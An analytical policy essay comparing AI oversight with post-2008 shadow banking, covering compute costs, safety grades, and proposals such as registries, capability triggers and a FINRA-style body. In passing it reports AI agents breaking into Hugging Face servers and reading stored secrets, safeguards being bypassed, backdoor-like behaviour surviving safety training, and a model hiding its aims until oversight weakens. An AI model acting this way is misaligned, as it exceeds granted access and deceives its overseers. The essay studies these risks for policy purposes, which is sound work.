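The case that some users move in response to controls is stronger, though companies set these controls. Developers of closed models watch for misuse and ban the users responsible. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that skilled attackers may therefore choose open-weight models or other providers, so Anthropic's reports probably understate what the best attackers do. This applies Goodhart's argument about laws to a company's safeguards. The claim about attackers is a guess, because Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models.

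Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since provided some support for it. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. As recently as 22 September, Martin had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software fixes.

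The agency's account doesn't establish why attackers chose these models. An open model lets them escape monitoring, but it is also much cheaper, and they might have chosen it for the price even if closed models had no safeguards. Resold access is a different problem because the model belongs to a prominent developer. Closer supervision of that developer could help, for example by checking how well it detects resellers.

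So far the spread of AI tools seems to have produced more of the familiar kinds of attack. Martin reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They were also easy to detect, and the agency said ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

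### Are the less visible developers more dangerous?

Even a "less visible" developer such as Z.ai can be fairly visible. It is a listed company, worth about $65 billion in July 2026, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. But Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so it would fall below California's $500 million threshold for a large developer even if its models were big enough. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and if that continues, it will pass the threshold in 2028.

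The broadest comparison of safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules and asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a "clear divide" between three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five it assessed (Z.ai, Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek). The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), added the French company Mistral and gave it the lowest score. DeepSeek and xAI also failed.

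These grades support the fourth premise only in part. DeepSeek and Mistral fit it, but xAI and Meta were also in the weaker group in 2025, and they are among the most conspicuous AI companies. Meta then rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a company's practices can change quickly while it remains just as well known. Mistral's position also suggests that being based in the EU, which has the strictest AI law of the three regions, has not yet made a company careful.

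The leaders didn't do well either. Anthropic came first in the summer with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. All three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index combines technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if its private practices are decent. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

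Tests of the models themselves provide more direct evidence. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated bad purpose.

A second tester, the non-profit SaferAI, found a sharper contrast. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get round those of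 xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The lasting difference between closed and open-weight models is that the developer of a closed model can repair it, ban a user or withdraw it altogether. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people who run it on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI therefore treats the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a permanent risk of misuse. It also points out that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a few months to prepare, if they have access to the best closed models first.

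A given ability is therefore more dangerous in an open-weight model when someone wants to misuse it. But closed models are more capable, and a model can do damage even when nobody is misusing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI then paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one.

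Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. Regulators were already focused on all four companies. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the model with the weaker safeguards, to help defend itself during the breach.

These cases don't prove that prominent laboratories are more accident-prone than smaller developers. Prominent laboratories run the most capable models, do more testing, and have reasons to disclose what goes wrong, including that California now requires incident reports. A smaller developer whose model broke into somebody's server during a test might not notice the break-in, and even if it did, it might have no legal duty to report it.

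## Where does the comparison with finance hold, and where does it break?

The history of banking is a good guide to which AI work could move outside the rules, but not to how much harm that work would do. In both industries, outsiders take over the work that needs the fewest scarce resources, and they depend on large firms to do it. But AI rules currently give developers much less reason to move work out of their reach than capital rules gave banks. One AI user might also be able to do severe harm alone, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

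### What a developer needs

After 2008, nonbanks took over the mortgages they could sell but not the ones a lender has to keep. The equivalent test for AI work is whether a developer can do it without huge amounts of computing power and many expert staff. Epoch AI found in 2024 that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a leading model, and research staff 29–49%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run from the price of renting chips:

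cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour.

The chip they use can do at most 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If a developer gets a quarter of that speed, each chip does about 8.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations an hour. The table applies their formula with a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range they consider.

| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent |
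|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying an open-weight model, as in the earlier virology example | 10<sup>22</sup> | 11,000 | $22,500 |
| Training a model at the EU's threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 11 million | $22.5 million |
| Training a model at California's threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 112 million | $225 million |

Modifying the open-weight model would take 64 chips about a week, which a small company or a university group could afford. Training a model at California's threshold would take 50,000 chips about three months. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on a draft of California's law, cites a lower estimate of $70 million for a run of that size in mid-2024. Cheaper chips would reduce all three costs proportionally, so the ratios between them would stay the same.

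Building a leading model costs far more than its final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about a tenth of that went to the final runs of released models. A newcomer that had to experiment as much would need about $2.3 billion of computing to produce a model whose final run cost $225 million. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

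Followers can skip some of the experiments by reading what the leaders publish or training on the outputs of their models. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If copying saves a lot of research, followers should spend a larger share of their computing budget on final training runs. MiniMax spent about 23%, though the figure could be as low as 12% without its video models. Z.ai spent about 12%. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

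Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. A year later it published GLM-5.2, which was only months behind the best closed models. That model probably cost more than the earlier budget implies, but staying a few months behind the leading developers clearly costs much less than building the best models first.

There are enough chips for more developers to try. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But the rest has become harder to get. Caputo expected in early 2025 that if ever-larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, the leaders would need fewer chips and newcomers could get them cheaply. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic kept buying, and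 the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. If two companies with a fifth of the world's AI computing kept growing a third faster than the total supply, they would have two-fifths of it within two and a half years.

So outsiders are unlikely to take over training the most advanced models, but they can already modify published ones. Those changes can be substantial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits, counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends the abilities of someone else's frontier model through further training or added tools.

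Nonbank mortgage companies could grow without deposits because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought their loans. Similarly, people who modify open-weight models can work without a large data centre because another company has already paid for the training. Companies that publish weights therefore strongly influence how much work outsiders can do.

### Renting from the giants

Most AI developers rent their chips, much as nonbanks borrow from banks. MiniMax rents all the computing it uses for research, and Z.ai rents most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that even the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

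Some compute providers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

Cloud companies that rent out chips can help regulators find AI developers, much as banks' loan records helped American officials find private credit funds. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it would almost certainly notice a customer that used 112 million chip-hours in three months. But a customer that used 11,000 chip-hours would look like thousands of others, and the bill doesn't show whether the customer was training a model on virology or on customer complaints. Cloud companies' records also don't cover developers who use their own chips, and American regulators have little power over a foreign developer that rents from a foreign company.

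Trouble at a small AI developer spreads less directly to the large firms it depends on than it would in finance. If a fund fails, the bank that lent to it may lose money and have to cut its own lending. But if a small developer's model causes a disaster, the large firm that rents it computing power loses a customer, and that firm's own models become no more dangerous.

AI developers are more likely to share faults than losses. Mehta lists several possible causes, including common base models, overlapping training data, and reliance on the same cloud providers and outside software. A jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, might work on several companies' models before any of them fixed it. Experiments have shown that hidden harmful behaviour can survive safety training, so a fault planted in a popular base model might reach many products built on it. Mehta cautions that nobody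 has established whether those experiments apply to leading commercial models.

Problems can also spread from the centre, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Supervisors would need to know which products share which components, but nobody collects that information systematically. Mehta points out that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks.

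### Harm from a single actor

Goodhart was content to leave small financial firms unsupervised if they could fail safely, and most can. A financial crisis usually happens when many firms get into trouble at once. California's AI law, by contrast, defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths. If one person with a modified model could cause such an incident, the share of AI work outside the rules would be a poor measure of the danger.

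Suppose ten covered developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Another 1,000 people have modified open-weight models, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup> = about 9.5%,

compared with about 1% for the ten developers. Even perfect supervision of the developers would reduce the total risk only from 10.4% to 9.5%. Yet if each developer used 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each outsider used 10<sup>22</sup>, the outsiders would account for just 1% of the computing. In the break-even formula, a share that small would hardly matter unless outside work were enormously more dangerous per unit, which is what these numbers assume.

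The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If each outsider's chance were 1 in a million, the outsiders' combined risk would be only 0.1%, and supervising the ten developers would be the better use of effort. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly been of familiar kinds, which is some reason for calm. New dangers should also usually appear first at the leading developers.

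Small firms have also done great damage in finance. The Reserve Primary Fund could set off the run of 2008 because other funds had the same weakness, and officials ended the run by addressing it across the industry. Protecting the likely targets of AI misuse, such as hospitals and power networks, follows the same logic.

AI developers could also fail together, as banks did. Mehta describes two scenarios. In one, a single model hides its aims until oversight weakens. In the other, several companies race to build more powerful systems that interact in ways nobody can control. Banking is a better guide to the second scenario than to harm by one user.

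### What leaving would save

Conduits were probably profitable for banks only because they reduced the capital banks had to hold. The rules for large AI models appear to give developers a much weaker motive to move out of regulators' reach. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including five extra staff for more than five months. That was 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion it expected a developer to invest in the model. The share was 1.34% for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because much of the compliance cost is the same whatever the model's size.

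The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it estimated the cost of complying with a draft article instead of the final law. It also compared that cost with the price of buying the chips, which makes the percentage smaller. But the €1.4 million compliance cost is still less than 1% of the $225 million rental bill in the table above.

Estimates for AI systems in general are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get round the AI Act, cites costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and increases of up to 17% in development costs. It argues that such costs, combined with heavy fines, encourage companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. Banks did the same with conduits. But these estimates aren't specific to frontier models, which cost far more to develop than most AI systems, so they show little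 about whether a leading developer would move.

Complying with American rules seems cheap too. Officials estimated that a proposed federal reporting rule would take a company 333 hours in the first year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, argues that official estimates are too low and includes estimates from three chatbots. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, while ChatGPT's and Grok's estimates were close to the official figure. At $200 an hour, even Claude's estimate comes to only $228,000. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 partly because the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed.

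The fines are no great threat either, since SB 53 caps each one at $1 million. The earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $225 million to train, that would have meant up to $22.5 million for the first violation and $67.5 million for each later one.

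Still, even a rule that costs little to follow can move activity if avoiding it costs less. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the law's thresholds. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could cut it by about a tenth and fall outside the law, probably without making the model much worse. Staying below the revenue threshold makes less sense, because a company would have to turn away customers to avoid some paperwork.

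Rules can burden developers in ways beyond the money they spend on compliance. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that audits in a draft federal bill could expose developers' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Delay could hurt developers even more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a developer that had to hold back a model for two months could lose half its lead. A rule requiring such delays might be well worth having, but it would give customers and investors a reason to look elsewhere, as capital rules did in banking.

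### After something goes wrong

A promise of public support can stop a run, as it did for money market funds in 2008, because much of the damage comes from the panic itself. No such promise would make a harmful AI model less dangerous. A company can withdraw a closed model but not one whose weights it has published, so the draft of SB 53 required a developer's safety plan to include a shutdown procedure only "to the extent" that the developer controlled the model. *SB 53 FAQs* explains that companies would not be responsible for controlling an open-weight model after its release, or punished for failing to report misuse they couldn't have known about. Governments and companies can still fix the software that attackers target with such a model.

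Expected rescues helped shadow banks grow. No government promises to compensate an AI developer's victims, so unsupervised developers don't get that subsidy. But investors who expect no rescue can protect themselves by demanding higher interest or refusing to lend, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack usually have no dealings with the model's developer and can't charge it for the risk.

### Mehta's attempt to borrow the bank rules

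Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* is a detailed attempt to adapt to AI the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Its proposal covers the models that leading developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangers to a government office, which would pass them to specialist groups with response plans ready. In the United States, the system would begin as a voluntary trial.

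Three scores would determine how many precautions each model needs. The main one estimates how much damage the model could do:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. In Mehta's example, a company trains a research assistant with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and gives it broad access to tools, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 employees use it, but it can change code that other systems rely on, so its reach is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below an illustrative limit of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest tier. But the company has disclosed too little for evaluators to be sure of either factor, so they use the highest plausible values, 0.85 and 0.25. The score rises to 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which puts the model in the strictest tier. The company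 is therefore penalized for disclosing too little, whereas the banks that reported all their loans to nonbanks under a single code were not.

The second score counts hours of expert testing, giving less weight to testers who work for the company or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the assistant falls short on that too. The company would have to restrict the assistant's network access, stop it from changing code and pay for an independent evaluation.

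Mehta would also designate "Systemically Important AI Institutions", modelled on the stricter tier for the world's biggest banks. These would be laboratories whose failure or compromise could harm the wider AI industry because of their models' abilities, their computing power or the number of products that depend on them. Their precautions would depend on the company's overall footprint as well as on each model. A table in the paper also puts major providers of computing power in this tier, which would include the companies that smaller developers rent from. Mehta acknowledges that the American designation of nonbanks has shifted with politics, and wants courts to be able to review each AI designation.

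Strict rules could push AI work underground, creating what Mehta calls "shadow AI". To reduce this risk, the proposed rules would cover only frontier projects and key computing providers. Their thresholds would move as the industry advanced, making it harder for companies to plan models that stayed just below them. Regular reviews would compare the rules' costs with their benefits, and start-ups could test products under lighter supervision. Mehta offers no evidence that AI work has gone underground and no estimate of how much might.

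The paper acknowledges that its analogy with finance has limits. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but no accounts show how capable a model is. There is also no market that continually prices the risk a laboratory creates. Z.ai and MiniMax have share prices, but those mostly reflect expected profits, not the harm their models might do to third parties.

These two differences are smaller than they look because the financial versions failed when they were most needed. Banks kept conduits off their balance sheets, and investors treated the conduits' debt as nearly risk-free until August 2007.

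The difference in speed is more serious. Mehta expects AI to change within weeks or months, while credit booms build over years. The American Council's 2026 proposal would generally give a financial company 180 days to deal with a danger before designation. In that time, open-weight models would probably catch up with whichever AI model had worried the regulators. The last difference is that AI has no lender of last resort, which Mehta takes as a reason to put more effort into prevention.

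Mehta also considers the objection that scores and tiers could create false confidence, since they would be estimates based on other estimates. Mehta replies that officials should treat the scores as measurements to test in exercises, not as proof of safety. That is sensible, but regulators would have to resist relying on the scores too early.

The proposal assumes that the major laboratories will comply with its rules. For developers that refuse, Mehta points to other tools, such as export controls and checks built into chips.

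## What kinds of oversight would reach developers outside the named group?

Several proposals would reach some of the developers that current AI laws leave out, but none would reliably reach a person who modifies an open-weight model in private. Registration and capability tests could cover foreign companies and low-revenue laboratories, and reports from computing providers could reveal large training runs. The best protection against someone working in private is probably to strengthen whatever that person might attack.

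### Registration

A registry would let a government know which advanced models exist before it decides how to regulate them. *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) proposes one for the United States, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends them to national governments generally.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a disclosure scheme in which a developer would tell the government a model's size, its training data, the tests the developer had run and the dangers it knew about. The model wouldn't have to pass any test, and only the government would see the information.

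Buyers would do much of the enforcement. A company that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty, just as an employer does for failing to check that a new worker is legally allowed to work in the country. Foreign developers would have to register to sell to American businesses. Officials could also suspend a dangerous model's registration, which would require its customers to stop using it.

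This would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue as soon as it tried to sell its model, but not while it used the model only internally. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads for its own use.

The threshold for registration matters a lot. The 2023 proposal set it just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. By Epoch AI's estimates, leading open-weight models take only about a quarter as much computing to train as GPT-4 did, so they would not need to register. Hadfield expects the threshold to change, since it marks the limit of what the government knows rather than the level at which models become dangerous. Because disclosure is less of a burden than compulsory testing, officials could also set a much lower threshold for it.

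Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, so that courts could find a person or company responsible for what each one does. The requirement would depend on what an agent does, such as signing contracts, and would apply however small its underlying model was. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, but if businesses refused to deal with unregistered ones, some kinds of fraud would be harder.

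### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes duties on a developer based on how its model performs in tests. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that a standards body choose benchmarks and treat any model that scores high enough as "frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, the models would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, and would exempt everything below the frontier.

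In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google, which owns Hassabis's company, proposes starting with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. It would then replace the threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

These two triggers could treat developers behind the frontier very differently. Hassabis wants the body to update its thresholds as AI improves. Suppose the threshold for a frontier-class model is a score of 50 in January and 70 in July. An open-weight model that scores 55 in July would be exempt, although the same score would have required review in January. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, they might never need review. Google's test would keep covering them if it stayed tied to a fixed level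 of danger, but it would also cover more developers each year as that level became cheaper to reach.

The main objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one imposes duties on them. A House bill from June 2026 would require frontier developers to report such capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Unless it also required testing, such a law could give developers more reason not to look.

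The objection is weakest for open-weight models, because officials can test them without the developer's help. For closed models, testers need access, and Tabassi and Duffy point out that companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time. They propose covering access, including to internal models, in the same multiyear agreements as the companies' funding, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw access or funding.

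Tabassi and Duffy also warn that the science of testing is immature. If a test has a four-point margin of error and the threshold is 60, a developer whose model scores 62 can reasonably dispute the result.

### Reports from computing providers

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed finding developers through the data centres they use. CNAS (2023) recommended that the government track the centres capable of training frontier models and require checks on heavy users, like banks' "know your customer" checks. Much of the information already exists because, as Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, cloud companies measure use by the chip-hour to bill for it. The United States doesn't appear to have a general rule requiring cloud companies to report it.

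A rule requiring computing providers to report their customers' usage would reveal large training runs, whatever the laboratory's revenue. A run at California's threshold takes 112 million chip-hours. A laboratory could split it among ten providers, but each would still see about 11 million chip-hours, and officials could add the figures together if all ten reported to the same office.

The rule would do little about small models or models that are already public, because modifying one takes too little computing to stand out. A limit low enough to catch these modifications would give the government a detailed record of private research, and Christoph lists government surveillance among the risks.

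Christoph would go further and make developers buy permits for large training runs. The regulator would limit the total computing available for these runs, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need permits for 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with a risk multiplier of 0.8, and for 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> with a multiplier of 1.5.

A permit system like this rewards safety, but it also rewards developers for keeping their training below the permit threshold, perhaps by splitting up their work. Unlike current AI laws, expensive permits could give developers the kind of motive to avoid regulation that capital rules gave banks.

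### An industry body under government supervision

Several of the 2026 proposals are modeled on FINRA, the industry body for American brokers. Brokers have to join FINRA, which writes and enforces their rules under the SEC's supervision.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a FINRA-style body for AI whose rules would cover any organisation with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, however little it earned. The supervising agency could add companies that had plainly arranged their business to escape the rules. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only if the body had certified the version they sold.

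Thomas puts the duty for foreign open-weight models on the companies that deploy them, because the developers have no incentive to comply. The supervising agency could test models at public expense and keep a list of those it clears. Companies could deploy only listed models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't weakened a model's safeguards or added dangerous abilities.

That would close much of the gap in the state laws around companies that modify open-weight models. Thomas concedes that the rules would reach business use better than individual use, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. The argument is more convincing for accidents than for deliberate attacks, since an attacker has no reason to file a truthful declaration.

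A charge on computing providers would fund the oversight body. Providers would pass the charge on to their customers, including those running foreign and open-weight models in American data centres. No single developer could then weaken the body by threatening to withhold funding.

Critics disagree about who should set the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts an industry body as one part of AI regulation but warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the credit ratings of the 2000s, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that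 rated those securities. They would let AI companies fund shared testing tools but not the setting of standards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about a private body that could shut a company out of the market. The Constitution requires close government control over that power, but close control would bring back the delays that an industry body is supposed to avoid. Cato proposes several specialised bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. The health department, for example, could oversee one for biological risks. Such a body might be well placed to examine models trained only on genetic data, which the state laws don't cover. Cato acknowledges that developers might try to choose the most lenient body, and proposes a common minimum standard to limit this.

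The Trump administration was considering a FINRA-like regulator in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order for an industry body circulated inside the administration but stalled.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, the strictest of the three on releases, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

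### When a weak rule backfires

A rule for companies that adapt other people's models can make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can happen, using a mathematical model with two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. They act in this order:

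1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the AI model and pays for whatever safety it adds.
4. The specialist adapts it and pays for any further safety.
5. They sell the product and split the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, because customers pay more for safer products. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds d, the final level is s and they split the revenue equally, then

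developer's profit = s/2 − d²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − d)².

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Once the specialist must reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist barely makes a profit, but still does better than if it dropped out.

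With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue if it added nothing to safety. At 0.5 or above, any product that reaches the market must be at least as safe as it would be without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs rise in this way.

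Rules on both companies can make both better off, as the last row shows. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would make the most money by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer a profit of only 0.125. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which the companies could improve performance as well as safety, and both effects persisted.

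This is a good argument for keeping the developer's duties and adding duties for companies that adapt its AI model. It applies best when the developer sells access to the AI model. A developer that gives it away gets no share of the adapting companies' revenue, so in the economic model it would add no safety even without a rule. The economic model also treats safety as something customers pay for, so it poorly describes dangers to people who aren't customers.

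### The costs of wider coverage

Wider coverage would cost small developers the most relative to their spending. If registration and testing cost $100,000, that would be about 0.04% of the $225 million computing bill for a model at California's threshold, but more than four times the $22,500 bill for modifying an open-weight model. Thomas argues that the costs of taking part are tiny compared with frontier-scale computing, but that comparison applies only to the first of these developers. Nobody appears to have measured what the proposals would cost small developers.

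Large companies could gain from this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. If companies that deploy open-weight models had to pay for compliance themselves, some would switch to a closed model from one of these three. That might make misuse easier to detect, but it would strengthen the companies that helped shape the proposals.

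Thomas recognises part of this danger and would let the supervising agency, not the industry body, set the membership threshold. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board. Neither measure would make compliance cheaper for small developers.

A ban on sharing models with their safeguards removed could also harm open research. Researchers sometimes remove safeguards to study how they fail, and others might be unable to check their work without the modified models. An exemption for research would help, but officials would have to decide who counted as a researcher.

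The cost and scarcity of experts also limit oversight. Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year, and Tabassi and Duffy call testing talent the scarcest resource. If each of the 160,000 modified Qwen models mentioned earlier took one expert a week to test, the work would occupy about 3,200 experts for a year, cost $3.2 billion, and leave those experts no time for the leading laboratories.

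These costs are a strong reason not to test every model, but a much weaker reason not to ask more developers to register. Modest requirements are also more likely to become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice passed.

### Strengthening the targets

Resilience means protecting the systems that people might use AI to attack, such as hospitals and power networks, so that misuse does less harm. It works no matter who built the model, so officials don't have to find the developer or decide where to set a threshold.

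In the earlier invented example of ten covered developers and 1,000 outsiders, perfect supervision of the ten reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe only from 10.4% to 9.5%. Protection that halved the risk from each of the ten and each outsider would reduce it from 10.4% to about 5.4%.

Evidence from real attacks gives some support for this approach. Britain's cyber security agency judged that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because vaccinating people takes longer than updating software.

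Supervising the leading developers can also help protect people from unsupervised ones, because defenders learn what to prepare for. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, considers closed models good indicators of what open-weight models will later be able to do, and recommends auditing the most capable ones. If an audit in January finds that a closed model can break into a common kind of hospital software, hospitals may have until about May to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same.

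Four months is a short time to update old equipment, and hospitals would have to pay for the updates even though they didn't create the danger. Governments could cover the cost themselves or charge AI companies through something like Thomas's levy on computing. Otherwise the hospitals with the least money would probably remain the easiest to attack.
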